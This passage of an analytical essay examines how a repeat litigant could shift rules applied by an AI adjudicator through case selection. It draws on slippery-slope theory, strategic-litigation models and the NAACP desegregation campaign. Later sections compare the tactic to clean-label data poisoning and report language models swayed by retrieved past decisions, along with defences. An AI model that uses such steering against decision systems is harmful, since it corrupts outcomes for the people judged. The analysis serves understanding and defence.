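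Later readers may also forget part of a ruling's reasoning. In *Smith v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court let the police obtain, without a warrant, a list of the numbers someone had dialled. The Court said that the numbers revealed little about the conversations, that telephone users know the company records them, and that people cannot expect privacy in what they hand to a third party. More than twenty years later, people used the case to argue for similar tracking on the Internet. According to Volokh, they had by then stopped discussing what users know, although that part of the reasoning didn't fit the Internet. If later readers forgot the notice requirement in the same way, "debt and notice" would become "debt", and Alder would not need the carpenter's dispute.

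A long record can make this worse. Copyright law leaves facts and ideas free for anyone to use, while the right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their name or likeness, leaves news reports and novels free. Volokh observes that some courts and commentators have drawn a much wider principle from such laws, that legislatures may create whatever intellectual property they like. He argues that this happens because each new law reinforces what the laws have in common, while each limit appears in only one law. Alder's disputes over training costs follow the same pattern. The ruling in the surgeon's case depends on her signature and the ruling in the engineer's case depends on what the engineer knew, but both support the idea that training creates a debt.

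Judges also tolerate small changes. Where a rule is vague, observers will accept any of several rulings as reasonable, and busy colleagues rarely fight over minor differences. A judge who finds four similar precedents close together may adopt their common rule without much thought and be sceptical only of a precedent that looks out of place. Academics and journalists have little reason to write about a slight mistake. A rule can therefore move in several small steps to a point that no court would have accepted in one. Much of this tolerance comes from a shortage of time, so an AI adjudicator might be less prone to it if it could re-examine every precedent from scratch for each ruling.

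The third mechanism is equal treatment. Volokh imagines nine Supreme Court justices who must choose between protecting all insults, allowing bans on bigoted insults only, and allowing bans on any insults. With one of the splits his example permits, their preferences look like this:

| Justices | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | protect all | allow all bans | allow bigoted only |
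| 3 | allow bigoted only | protect all | allow all bans |
| 4 | allow all bans | allow bigoted only | protect all |

A direct move from protecting all insults to allowing all bans fails by five votes to four, but a move to the middle position passes by seven to two. The first two justices, who think it unfair to single out bigoted insults, then join the last four to allow all bans, by six to three. This is the result that the three who wanted the middle position like least. Five justices would still prefer to return to full protection, but they lose their majority if even one of them feels bound by precedent.

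Volokh thinks something similar may have happened, in the opposite direction, in American free speech law. The Supreme Court first protected political advocacy unless it created a "clear and present danger". In 1948 it extended protection to entertainment because the line between politics and entertainment was hard to apply, and it later protected most sexual material. No precedent required either extension. Justice William Douglas wrote in the early 1950s that obscenity was "beyond the pale", but he later firmly supported protecting most sexual material.

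An adjudicator with one consistent set of preferences could not follow the path in the voting example. If it preferred the middle position to the start, and the end to the middle, it would also prefer the end to the start and could go there directly. An adjudicator that decided by majority vote among several AI models could follow that path, and Alder could then look for a compromise that made the next step possible.

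Most of Volokh's examples are hypothetical, and he doesn't estimate how often slippage happens. He accepts that it would be unlikely if decision-makers were fully rational, had unlimited time, and each preferred options closer to their own single favourite. But in one model even a fully rational judge can give way, so rationality alone might not protect an AI adjudicator.

### The cost of treating like cases differently

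*Analogical Persuasion* (Baker and Mezzetti, 2020) models a judge who wants to decide each case correctly but also dislikes deciding similar cases differently. Each case has a position between 0 and 1, which is the probability that one particular outcome is right. The judge's penalty for deciding two cases differently is k × (1 − distance between them), so it is k for identical cases and zero for cases at opposite ends.

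Alder could use this to win the dispute it most wants, against the man of twenty who received only an ordinary childhood education. Suppose the adjudicator puts his dispute at 0, certain that he owes nothing, and puts that of the surgeon who signed an agreement at 1, certain that she must pay. It thinks the engineer probably should pay, and puts that dispute at 0.7. Alder argues that excusing the man would require excusing the engineer, and then the surgeon. Let the loss from each mistake be 1 and let k be 5, as in one of Baker and Mezzetti's examples.

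| Ruling | Expected cost of mistakes | Cost of inconsistency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pay | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Nobody pays | 1.7 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Only the engineer and the surgeon pay | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Only the surgeon pays | 0.7 | 3.5 | 4.2 |

The adjudicator's best option is to make all three pay, so it rules against a man it is certain owes nothing. To get this ruling, Alder only had to convince the adjudicator that it would have to decide the other two disputes as well, and didn't need to have won any earlier one.

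With these values, Alder's argument works only if the middle case chosen for comparison lies between 0.5 and 0.8. At 0.9, the adjudicator easily separates the man from the engineer and releases him. At 0.1, it releases them both and charges the surgeon. At 0.3, the argument backfires because the consistent course that requires the least compromise is to release everyone, so Alder loses the surgeon's dispute as well.

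The argument gets stronger as Alder adds comparisons. Suppose the adjudicator cares only about the outcomes of the two end cases and about treating neighbouring cases alike, and thinks it worse to release the surgeon wrongly than to charge the man wrongly. Let k be the penalty it assigns to treating two identical people differently. If k is 1.5 and there is a single comparison at the midpoint, the adjudicator can break the chain between neighbouring cases for a penalty of 0.75, which is less than the penalty for wronging the man. With three evenly spaced comparisons, the penalty for a break anywhere is 1.125, so it charges him. As Alder adds more, the penalty for a break approaches k. Nozick's stubborn listener has a low k, and if k is zero, no chain of comparisons works.

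An opponent can sometimes defeat the argument by pointing to a case just like the present one. In Baker and Mezzetti's example, opponents of same-sex marriage warned that allowing it would lead to plural marriage, and supporters replied that a court which let states ban same-sex marriage would also have to let them ban interracial marriage. If all the cases matter equally, this reply always works in the model. In the Alder example, the man's advocate would mention a second man of twenty with the same upbringing. The loss from charging everyone would then be 2.3, while the loss from releasing everyone would still be 1.7. Both the man and the surgeon go free, because at this k the adjudicator would rather make a clear mistake than draw a line. If the adjudicator doesn't care about the intermediate cases, the man's advocate does better to stay silent, since each added case gives the adjudicator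 another reason to decide them all the same way.

The model shows that such persuasion is possible, and in real courts it has both worked and failed. In 1978, a federal appeals court refused to let Skokie, Illinois, stop a Nazi march, partly because it could not distinguish that speech in principle from other provocative speech it had to protect. In 2015, the warning about plural marriage failed to persuade the Supreme Court. Whether an AI adjudicator would be persuaded depends on how strongly its designers trained it to be consistent, and stronger training would make it easier for Alder to persuade.

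### When a victory makes the next step harder

In Horty's reason model, each victory for Alder adds a ranking in Alder's favour, and only a victory for a leaver can restrict what Alder may win later. Schraub (2013) argues in *Sticky Slopes* that a victory in real litigation often blocks the next one. He finds that courts and advocates repeatedly make this argument, especially about minority rights.

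Sometimes legal doctrine is the cause, because it gives marginalised groups less protection as they gain political power. Victories can also provoke a backlash, the public may tire of a problem that never seems to go away, or opponents may later use the winning argument for their own side. This last effect could easily happen to Alder. It beats the surgeon by arguing that she signed an agreement, and the bookkeeper replies that, by Alder's own account, a signature creates the debt, and he never signed. The ruling against the surgeon does not logically require his release, since it establishes only that a signature was enough to create a debt. But he can still use it to persuade, much as Alder uses its comparisons.

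Schraub therefore argues that movements keep fighting over what past victories meant. He also warns that judges sometimes cite an earlier victory to hide a less acceptable reason for refusing the next one. His examples mostly concern groups that start out weak, and a rich community might suffer less from these effects. Alder can pay advocates to defend its reading of the surgeon's ruling in every later dispute, while the bookkeeper may not know that another reading exists. Backlash may be the greater danger to Alder, because Birch and Cedar can see the rulings accumulate and could start paying for the leavers' defence.

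## The mathematics of choosing cases to move a rule

A campaigner can sometimes move a rule even if the court that sets the precedents never changes its mind. Dutz, Shao and colleagues demonstrate this with a mathematical model in *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* (2025). In the model, a high court decides every case by a fixed view, and lower courts see only its rulings and must infer a rule from them. By choosing which cases the high court rules on, the campaigner can lead the lower courts to a rule that the high court would reject.

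### The high court, the lower courts and the campaigner

The high court's view is a function f*, which takes the facts of a case and returns "grant" or "refuse". The lower courts apply a learning method to the record of rulings and arrive at their own rule, f, which always agrees with every ruling in the record. The campaigner has a goal, g, which is the rule it would like the lower courts to apply. It knows both f* and the learning method, and it picks cases for the high court so as to make

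P( f(x) ≠ g(x) )

as small as possible, where x is a case drawn at random from those the campaigner cares about. It doesn't care whether it wins any particular case.

In the simplest version, each case is a point on a line, and the lower courts decide each new case the way the high court decided the most similar past one, a method called nearest neighbour.

### Moving a boundary from 0.50 to 0.70

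Suppose for now that Alder, Birch and Cedar have a two-level court of this kind instead of a single adjudicator. Every claim against a leaver has a position between 0 and 1. The claim against the surgeon who signed an agreement is close to 0, and a claim for an ordinary childhood education is close to 1. The high court would grant every claim below 0.50 and refuse the rest. Alder wants the lower courts to grant claims up to 0.70 but no higher, because the weakest claims are the kind that Birch and Cedar could bring against people who move to Alder.

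Alder brings a claim at 0.45 and wins, then brings a hopeless claim at 0.95 and loses. The lower courts follow whichever ruling is closer to a new claim, so they now grant any claim below the midpoint, 0.70. The high court decided both cases correctly, but it would refuse every claim the lower courts now grant between 0.50 and 0.70.

Now suppose the record already contains a loss at 0.55, perhaps because one leaver refused to settle.

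| Rulings in the record | Boundary the lower courts learn |
|---|---|
| Win at 0.45, loss at 0.95 | 0.70 |
| The same, plus an earlier loss at 0.55 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a new win just below 0.50 | about 0.525 |

Alder can't move the boundary past about 0.525, because it cannot win a claim at or above 0.50, and further losses at the weak end make no difference while the loss at 0.55 is closer. Alder had hoped to move the boundary 0.20 past the high court's line, but one earlier ruling has reduced that to 0.025.

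In general, if the strongest losing claim so far is at L, Alder can push the boundary to about (0.50 + L)/2. An ordinary caseload is therefore good protection. If 20 earlier disputes had been picked at random from the whole range, the strongest losing claim would on average be about 0.05 above the high court's line, which leaves Alder as little room as the loss at 0.55 does. Deciding a few test disputes near 0.50 in advance would have a similar effect.

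At the opposite extreme, a record without losses would leave the lower courts only wins to compare a new claim with, so they would grant every claim. If Alder did want everyone to pay, it would do best to leave out the claim at 0.95 and settle every dispute it might lose.

### Why a campaigner has to plan ahead

Losing at 0.95 did not hurt Alder, which wanted the lower courts to refuse such claims anyway. Dutz and colleagues show that a ruling can help a campaigner even when the campaigner wanted the opposite result in that case. Suppose a campaigner wants only claims below 0.05 granted, and the high court would refuse exactly those and grant all others. There are no precedents yet, and the model assumes that lower courts without precedents grant everything, so they depart from the campaigner's goal in 95% of cases. The campaigner brings a claim at 0.03, which it wants granted, and the high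 court refuses it. With that refusal as their only precedent, the lower courts refuse everything and depart from the goal in only 5% of cases.

A court is unlikely to disagree with a campaigner about every case, but a milder version could happen to Alder. Suppose the record contains only a win at 0.49, so the lower courts grant every claim, and Alder has no dispute weaker than 0.69 to bring. Alder would like to win at 0.69 but will lose. The loss still lowers the boundary from 1 to 0.59, and the share of claims on which the lower courts depart from Alder's goal falls from 30% to 11%. An auditor therefore cannot assume from a campaigner's defeats that its campaign is failing.

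Choosing the best case at each step can do permanent damage. Suppose a stricter high court grants only claims below 0.20, the campaigner wants a boundary at 0.40, and the record is empty. A refusal anywhere on the line improves the rule equally, by changing it from "grant everything" to "refuse everything", so a campaigner who looks only one step ahead has no reason to prefer one losing claim to another. If it picks 0.45, it can never move the boundary past about 0.325, the midpoint between 0.20 and 0.45. If it had planned both cases together, it could have won at 0.10 and lost at 0.70, which would have put the boundary at exactly 0.40.

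Planning two cases at a time isn't always enough either. Suppose the cases differ only in the leaver's age, from 0 to 90, and the high court would release anyone under 30 or over 60 from their debts but nobody in between. The campaigner wants the lower courts to do the same. With an empty record, they release everyone and get a third of people wrong. No pair of cases improves on this, because one release and one refusal create only one boundary. If the lower courts refuse everyone in the middle group, they also wrongly refuse everyone under 30 or everyone over 60. Three cases, at ages 15, 45 and 75, put the boundaries at exactly 30 and 60.

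Sometimes the campaigner has to make the lower courts' rule less accurate before correcting it. Suppose the high court grants claims below 0.50 and, for a special reason, also grants those between 0.70 and 0.80. The campaigner again wants exactly what the high court wants. The record contains a win at 0 and a loss at 1, so the lower courts use a boundary of 0.50 and are wrong only about the claims between 0.70 and 0.80. Any single new case that changes their rule will make it less accurate, but four cases together will correct it.

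| Case added | High court's ruling | Claims the lower courts now decide wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 10% |
| 0.75 | Grant | 27.5% |
| 0.65 | Refuse | 25% |
| 0.35 | Grant | 7.5% |
| 0.85 | Refuse | 0% |

In the last two examples the campaigner only wanted the lower courts to follow the high court faithfully, so honest reformers need to plan as much as anyone. This need favours repeat players such as Alder, which can afford to bring several cases and wait for the last one.

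### Searching for the best set of cases

A real campaigner can only bring disputes that exist. With 40 available, it could bring more than a trillion combinations. By Theorem 1, the campaigner can find the best combination without trying them all, provided that cases lie on a line and lower courts use nearest neighbour. For a pool P of available disputes, the search takes on the order of |P|² calculations, or about 1,600 for a pool of 40. The result holds for any goal and any existing record.

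The method works from left to right along the line. Let T[j] be the smallest error the campaigner can achieve if dispute j is the rightmost one it brings. Then

T[j] = min{ Eⱼ , minᵢ ( T[i] − Rᵢ + Rᵢⱼ ) }

where i runs over the disputes to the left of j. Eⱼ is the error if the campaigner brings j alone. Rᵢ is the error to the right of i if i is the last dispute it brings, and Rᵢⱼ is the error there if j comes next. The shortcut works because a new ruling to the right of i cannot change how the lower courts decide anything to the left of i, so the campaigner can keep its earlier calculations and update only the rest. At the end it takes the smallest T[j] and checks whether bringing no cases at all would be better. A slightly larger table gives the best choice of at most k cases, for a campaigner with a limited budget.

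The search returns an unordered set of cases, because the order in which they are brought doesn't affect the final rule. The high court would rule the same way on each case whenever it came, and the lower courts look only at the finished record. Replaying Alder's disputes in a different order would therefore not reveal this kind of capture, because every order would give a boundary of 0.70.

### When a rule depends on several facts

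Most disputes depend on more than one fact. Dutz and colleagues also treat a case as a list of d numbers, and a rule as a straight boundary between granted and refused cases. With two facts the boundary is a line, and with three it is a plane. The lower courts choose the boundary with a support vector machine (SVM), a standard method that places it as far as possible from the nearest rulings on either side.

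Suppose the two facts are how much Alder spent on someone's training and how clearly that person agreed to stay, each scored from 0 to 10. The high court grants a claim when the two scores add up to more than 10. Alder wants the court to ignore the agreement score and grant its claim whenever the spending score is above 5.

It brings two nearly identical disputes, each with an agreement score of 5. In the first, spending scores 5.1, for a total of 10.1, and the high court grants the claim. In the second, spending scores 4.9, for a total of 9.9, and the high court refuses. The boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two cases is "spending above 5", whatever the person agreed to. A lower court therefore makes a leaver who agreed to nothing pay if his spending score is 6. The high court would have released him, because his total is only 6.

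Theorem 4 states when a campaigner can reach its goal exactly, assuming it can bring any case it likes. Let θ be the angle between two arrows, one at right angles to the high court's boundary and one at right angles to the goal's boundary, each pointing to the side where claims succeed. The campaigner can reach g if and only if one of these conditions holds:

- 0° < θ < 90°, the record contains no ruling on a case where f* and g disagree, and no ruling lies exactly on the boundary of g.
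- θ = 0°, and no ruling in the record is closer than δ to the boundary of g. Here δ is the larger of two distances, from that boundary to the region where the high court grants claims and to the region where it refuses them.

Two cases are enough whenever g is within reach. The campaigner picks one case that the high court will grant and one that it will refuse. The two lie directly opposite each other across the boundary the campaigner wants, at equal distances from it. If they are closer together than any other pair of opposite rulings, they alone determine where the boundary goes. Alder's two disputes work this way, with θ at 45°.

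The angle limits how far a campaigner can move the rule. The high court's boundary separates the claims that succeed from those that fail, so the boundary the lower courts learn must be less than 90° from it. That still leaves a lot of room. Alder could teach the lower courts to count agreement against its claims at half the weight they give to spending, because that rule is about 72° from the high court's. It could not get them to count agreement against its claims as heavily as they count spending in its favour, because the angle would then be 90°.

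The conditions on the record explain why the loss at 0.55 was so damaging in the earlier example. Alder's goal of 0.70 is 0.20 away from the nearest claims the high court would grant, so δ is 0.20, and any past ruling between 0.50 and 0.90 prevents Alder from reaching the goal. The loss at 0.55 is only 0.15 away from it. A loss at 0.80 would also prevent Alder from reaching the goal, even though Alder agrees that such claims should fail. On a line with one boundary, an SVM and nearest neighbour both place the boundary at the midpoint between the closest win and loss, so Alder could then push it only to about 0.65.

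With two facts, a single ruling that released the man who agreed to nothing would stop Alder from reaching its exact goal. Alder might still get close by tilting the boundary just enough to leave him on the other side. When a campaigner can't reach its goal, it looks for the closest rule it can reach and teaches that instead.

Alder may not have two disputes as well matched as 5.1 and 4.9. From a limited pool, it never needs more than d + 1 cases to produce any rule that the pool allows, but it has to find the right ones. The paper's method is to try every combination of up to that many cases. With 100 disputes and two relevant facts, there are about 167,000 combinations. With ten facts, there are more than 100 trillion. A faster method may exist, but Theorem 1 guarantees a quick search only for cases on a line.

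Agreement dropped out of the lower courts' rule because the two disputes scored the same on it, so the rulings did not show that it mattered. The high court could have prevented this with one sentence of explanation, but courts in the model give outcomes without reasons. In Horty's reason model, by contrast, the stated reason determines how far a ruling extends. Dutz and colleagues suggest adding reasons to their model, which would probably make Alder's trick harder, though Alder could then campaign for the reasons it wanted.

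### Removing old precedents

High courts change their views, often because their members change, and the record then contains rulings that the present court would not make. In an extension of the model, the high court discards an old precedent only when a new ruling makes the record contradictory, meaning that no straight boundary could fit every ruling. Even then, it discards only rulings it disagrees with, and no more than it has to.

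By Theorem 5, if g meets the conditions of Theorem 4, a campaigner can get the old rulings discarded and reach g with at most 2d + 1 cases, where d is the number of facts that matter. That is five cases for two facts and 21 for ten, however many old rulings there are. Bringing every unwelcome old case again might take hundreds. Two of the cases set the new boundary. The others surround the old rulings so that no straight boundary can fit both old and new, and the court must discard the old ones.

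A real campaigner should expect a larger number, because the proof uses cases with facts as extreme as necessary, such as a community that spent an almost unlimited sum on one person. Such extreme cases don't help with nearest neighbour on a line, where the campaigner can remove an old ruling only by bringing a case with exactly the same facts.

Overruling also doesn't help Alder with precedents that the high court still agrees with. If the court would still refuse the claim at 0.55, Alder can't remove that loss, and its campaign stays blocked.

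### What the campaigner has to know

The model favors Alder by assuming that it knows the high court's view perfectly. Suppose Alder believes that the court grants claims below 0.50, but the true line is at 0.43. Its claim at 0.45 loses, and after that it can't push the boundary past 0.44. A more cautious Alder would bring claims at 0.40 and 1.00, which also give a boundary of 0.70 and leave room for error. Random variation in rulings would have a similar effect, because a loss near the line limits the boundary just as much when it comes from bad luck as when it comes from miscalculation.

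Alder is also the only party that can bring disputes in the model. If Cedar could bring disputes too, it would look for one just above 0.50 and make sure that Alder lost it. Dutz and colleagues list uncertain rulings and rival litigators as open questions, and say that we may not be able to learn anything about the American courts from such a simple model.

*Algorithmic Learning Foundations for Common Law* (Hartline, Linna and colleagues, 2022) also treats the common law as a process that learns from cases, but nobody in its model is campaigning. The people involved don't know the court's rule and care only about their own disputes. When going to court costs too much relative to what they gain, they bring too few cases, and inaccurate outcomes persist in the disputes they settle. Compelling them to go to court, or rewarding them for it, makes the errors disappear over time. The 20 random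 disputes on Alder's line have the same effect, so anyone who wants to limit a campaigner has a reason to make litigation cheap for everyone else.

### The likeness to data poisoning

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem called data poisoning, in which an attacker adds examples to a machine learning system's training data so that the system makes mistakes the attacker has chosen. The obvious method is adding false examples, such as a picture of a cat labelled "dog". In a clean-label attack, every added example has the correct label, and the harm comes from which examples the attacker picks. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed that such attacks can work on image recognition systems.

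Alder's campaign has the same structure, because the high court labels each case correctly by its own standards. The main difference is that a poisoner usually wants to cause a mistake on one particular future example, while a campaigner wants to move the whole rule.

Avrim Blum and Han Shao, who co-wrote the litigation paper, had already worked on the theory of these attacks. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) points out that if a learner already has plenty of ordinary examples, correctly labelled additions cannot raise its overall error rate by much, although they can still force particular mistakes. Alder was able to shift a fifth of all claims because Alder had chosen almost everything in the record. But ordinary examples give less protection when a rule weighs several facts. For straight boundaries, the number of examples needed to prevent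 particular mistakes grows exponentially with the number of facts, even if a clear gap separates the two kinds of case, and no number is enough if there is no gap.

The learning method also affects how easily an attacker can cause mistakes. In one example, the right answer is "yes" only within some unknown range, which the learner must estimate. A learner that assumes the narrowest range consistent with the cases it has seen is hard to attack, because adding correctly labeled cases can only bring its estimate closer to the truth. If the learner assumes the widest range instead, an attacker can sometimes force a mistake on almost any new case.

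Similarly, Alder gained ground because nearest neighbour extends each ruling halfway to the next. In Horty's result model, a successful claim binds later courts only on claims at least as strong. If the lower courts granted only those claims, no series of correct rulings could take them past 0.50. The drawback for Alder is that it would lose sound claims between 0.45 and 0.50 until it won one in that range.

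Another defence is to let the learner abstain when it is unsure. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) gives ways to limit both the mistakes and the unnecessary abstentions of such learners, even though an adversary chooses some of the examples. If the lower courts worked like this after Alder's win at 0.45 and loss at 0.95, they would decide only the claims outside that range and send the rest, at first half of all claims, to the high court. Each new ruling would narrow the range.

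### Whether the model applies to a single AI adjudicator

An AI adjudicator might have no lower courts. If it reasoned afresh from the founding rules in every dispute, it would refuse claims above 0.50 whatever the record contained, and Alder would gain nothing by choosing its cases. But the model applies if the adjudicator deliberates fully in some disputes and decides the rest by a method that uses fewer resources and relies on the record. Full deliberation then plays the role of the high court, and routine decisions play the role of the lower courts. Designers could easily end up with this arrangement if there are many disputes and full deliberation uses a lot of resources.

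Engineers have already built systems that decide by matching new cases to old ones. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a content moderation system from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu that compares each post with a library of 40,000 past decisions and finds the 16 most similar. Each of the 16 gets one vote if it is similar enough to the post, and if none is, the post goes to a human. A campaigner would find it harder to sway this vote than to sway a system that follows only the nearest case. Even so, Lu and colleagues warn that many nearly identical cases can overwhelm a vote, and that one kind of decision can dominate simply because the library holds more of it. A repeat player like Alder could cause both problems.

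Language models that read past cases alongside written rules are less predictable. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on borderline requests for refunds and similar payments, each presented with three past cases nearly identical to it. Changing only the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate of one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, by 39 percentage points. Past cases that resembled a different request had a much smaller effect, so in this respect the model behaved rather like a nearest-neighbour court. Three other models also tended to follow the recorded decisions, but the largest Claude and GPT models did not.

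The facts of the past cases often had the opposite effect. DeepSeek approved 51.5% of the borderline requests when it saw no past cases, but only 40% when it saw three in which clearly deserving requests had rightly succeeded. The borderline requests may have looked weak next to them. This comparison matters most for Alder because a campaigner in the litigation model can add only correct rulings. It suggests that an easy victory could hurt Alder's next, weaker claim.

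Even where the model applies, it shows only the routine decisions changing, while the adjudicator's own view stays at 0.50. Any leaver who obtained full deliberation would get the right result, and one fully deliberated dispute at 0.55 would bring the routine boundary back from 0.70 to 0.50. A change in the adjudicator's own view would have to come from the pressures that Volokh describes, such as coming to believe the principle behind earlier rulings.

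This protection depends on keeping routine decisions out of the record. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) finds that when AI agents store past work and use it as a guide, an error in one stored task can spread to later ones. Suppose the adjudicator stored its routine decisions as precedents, starting from the win at 0.45 and the loss at 0.95. It grants a claim at 0.69, which moves the boundary to 0.82. It then grants one at 0.81, which moves the boundary to 0.88, and further claims chosen this way would keep moving it towards 0.95. The order of claims now matters a great deal. If the claim at 0.81 had come first, the adjudicator would have refused it, and the boundary would have fallen to 0.63.

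Training the adjudicator on its own record could remove the protection. Caputo compares precedent in law to training data in AI, since both supply the patterns that new decisions follow. If designers retrained the adjudicator on a record that included its routine decisions, its full deliberation might begin to follow those decisions too. The adjudicator would then have no fixed view at 0.50 to return to, and the mathematics of a fixed high court would no longer describe it.

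## The NAACP's campaign against segregated education

In the litigation model, the campaigner chooses cases freely and the high court's view never changes. The NAACP's campaign against segregated education, the best-known campaign in a real court, succeeded without either condition. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the US Supreme Court allowed states to separate the races if they gave both equal facilities. On 17 May 1954, in *Brown v. Board of Education*, it ruled that segregated public schools are unconstitutional. Both rulings interpreted the same words of the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws".

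Much of the change came through cases brought by the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organisation founded in 1909.

### The money and the first plan

In 1920 a Harvard undergraduate named Charles Garland refused an inheritance of about $1 million. Roger Baldwin, the founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, persuaded him to accept it and give it to a new foundation, known as the Garland Fund. In 1929 a committee of the Fund proposed spending about $300,000 on lawsuits for the rights of Black Southerners. The next year the board voted six to five to approve a smaller plan of $100,000 (Francis 2019, *The Price of Civil Rights*).

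The Wall Street crash then shrank the Fund, and the NAACP received barely $30,000. Witt (2022) writes in *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* that the campaign received 3% of the Fund's spending over twenty years.

The NAACP hired Nathan Margold, a Harvard-trained lawyer, to work out how to use the grant. His 1931 report recommended attacking segregation as the Southern states practised it, with separate schools that were plainly unequal. If the courts ended compulsory separation, a district would find it harder to direct money by race. Margold thought the more obvious approach, suing districts that spent less on Black pupils than on white ones, would never work. According to Witt, he foresaw costly trials over the details of hundreds of districts, and then endless evasion by the officials who lost.

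Margold hoped to force states to choose between spending far more on Black schools and opening one set of schools to everyone, according to *NAACP v. Jim Crow*, published by the American Federation of Teachers (AFT). He did not propose to attack segregation in every circumstance, which he thought would provoke "intense opposition, ill-will and strife".

Charles Hamilton Houston, who had run Howard University's law school, took over the campaign in the mid-1930s with a budget of $10,000. That was too little to challenge segregation in both schools and transport, so he dropped transport. The NAACP would keep demanding the equality that *Plessy* promised, but he directed new effort to graduate and professional schools first.

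AFT gives several reasons why the NAACP targeted law schools first. A state might have hundreds of school districts but only one law school, so a single victory would affect the whole state. A district could defend a worse Black school by arguing that its pupils had different needs, but a state with no law school for Black students had no such school to defend. A ruling would affect few white families, and the students were adults, so the political reaction would be milder. Judges also knew from experience what a good legal education involved.

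### From one law school to the next

Donald Murray had lived all his life in Baltimore and had a degree from Amherst College. The University of Maryland's law school rejected him solely because he was Black. Houston and a young Baltimore lawyer, Thurgood Marshall, asked the Maryland courts to order his admission. The state replied that it offered Black students scholarships to study elsewhere.

Maryland's highest court examined the state's scholarship offer in *Pearson v. Murray* (1936), reproduced by BlackPast. The state had budgeted $10,000 for scholarships of $200 each, and 380 people had asked for application forms in less than three weeks. The scholarships covered only tuition, so Murray would have had to pay for travel and lodging himself. The court ordered the law school to admit him because the state had no other law school. It accepted that a state could separate the races and left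 open whether a more generous scholarship would have been enough.

The NAACP could now ask courts in other states to follow Maryland's example, though none of them had to. Lloyd Gaines began his suit against the University of Missouri three months later. Missouri's supreme court distinguished his case from Murray's because the state had said it intended to open a law school for Black students when one was needed, and until then it would pay their full tuition in a neighbouring state.

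The US Supreme Court rejected both grounds in *Missouri ex rel. Gaines v. Canada* (1938). A plan to open a law school did not give Gaines a legal education, and the quality of the schools in Kansas or Iowa was "beside the point". Missouri had to provide for him within its own borders, even if he was the only Black applicant. The ruling settled the question the Maryland court had left open. But the Court also repeated that separate schools were lawful if equal. Justice McReynolds, dissenting, suggested that Missouri might now close its law school, which would hurt white students without helping Gaines.

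States could still promise a separate school and then delay opening it. Ada Lois Sipuel challenged this delay after the University of Oklahoma's law school rejected her. The Supreme Court heard her case, *Sipuel v. Board of Regents*, on 7 and 8 January 1948. On 12 January, it required Oklahoma to provide her with a legal education as soon as it did so for anyone else. According to AFT, Marshall had also tried to argue in a law school case of the late 1940s that separate facilities are inherently unequal, but the Court decided that case without addressing the point.

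The Supreme Court of Oklahoma (1948) also relied on *Gaines* when Sipuel's case returned to it. The court quoted the decision's approval of equal facilities in separate schools and observed that the US Supreme Court had not since held otherwise. It treated educating her as the duty of the state's higher education regents, who might provide a separate school.

Heman Sweatt, a letter carrier, applied to the University of Texas law school in 1946, and a trial judge gave the state six months to create a separate law school for Black students. The first version had two rented rooms, two part-time teachers and no library, but the judge found it equal to the University of Texas. Before an appeal court could hear the case, the legislature appropriated $100,000 towards a better school, which would begin in an Austin basement. The case went back to the same judge, who found this school equal as well.

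Marshall used the second trial to put evidence on the record for a higher court. The University of Texas had 16 full-time law teachers and 850 students, while the new school had no full-time teachers and hardly any students. He also called Robert Redfield, an anthropologist with a law degree, who testified that segregation left both races ignorant and suspicious of each other. Marshall then asked the Supreme Court either to order Sweatt's admission because the new school was inferior, or to hold that separation itself produces inequality and overrule *Plessy*.

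In 1950 the Court ordered his admission but left *Plessy* in place. In judging equality, it counted advantages that Texas could not quickly reproduce, such as a law school's reputation and the influence of its former students. *Graduate Schools Admit Negroes* (1950), written a few months later, described the ruling as a step beyond the earlier cases because the Court had defined more fully what it meant by equal.

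The Court decided *McLaurin v. Oklahoma State Regents for Higher Education* (1950) at the same time. A lower court, citing *Gaines* and *Sipuel*, had held that Oklahoma must educate George McLaurin. The University of Oklahoma admitted him but made him sit apart from white students. He had the same teachers and the same books, so the separation was almost the only inequality left. The Court ordered the university to stop treating him differently.

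After *McLaurin*, the NAACP could ask why separation should harm a graduate student but not a child. The legal historian Tomiko Brown-Nagin told the Harvard Gazette in 2018 that 1950 was the year the NAACP moved from testing *Plessy* to an all-out attack on school segregation. Bradley's *A Call to Secure Equal Educational Opportunities for All* lists the five cases that the Supreme Court heard together as *Brown*. Families and their lawyers filed them between November 1950 and July 1951 in Kansas, South Carolina, Virginia, Delaware and Washington, D.C., with more than 200 plaintiffs. After a first hearing in December 1952, the Court asked for a second hearing on what the Fourteenth Amendment had meant to those who adopted it. The lawyers raised about $14,000 to prepare, and won in May 1954.

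### How much of it was planned

In *The NAACP's Legal Strategy against Segregated Education, 1925-1950* (1987), the legal historian Mark Tushnet argues that the campaign took shape as the NAACP responded to its earlier cases and to its opponents. He rejects some scholars' description of it as a plan carried out step by step, although in hindsight each case seems to lead to the next. As Stone (1990) summarises his argument in a review of the book, the NAACP had litigated school cases for reasons unrelated to strategy, and the accumulated precedents made schools a more attractive target. Its opponents also forced it to improvise. When it won suits against pay scales that openly gave Black teachers less, some school boards switched to "merit" ratings, and its lawyers had to find a new line of attack.

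Other evidence supports Tushnet. In the Scottsboro case of 1931, Alabama courts sentenced a group of Black teenagers to death on false charges of rape. Witt (2025), in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)*, argues that the case upset Margold's careful plan and forced the NAACP's lawyers to think about mass politics and public opinion. The lawyers also didn't originate all the cases in *Brown*. In Virginia, high school students walked out in April 1951 because they wanted a better building, and only afterwards met the NAACP's lawyers, who turned their complaint into a challenge to segregation. The South Carolina case grew out of a request for school buses.

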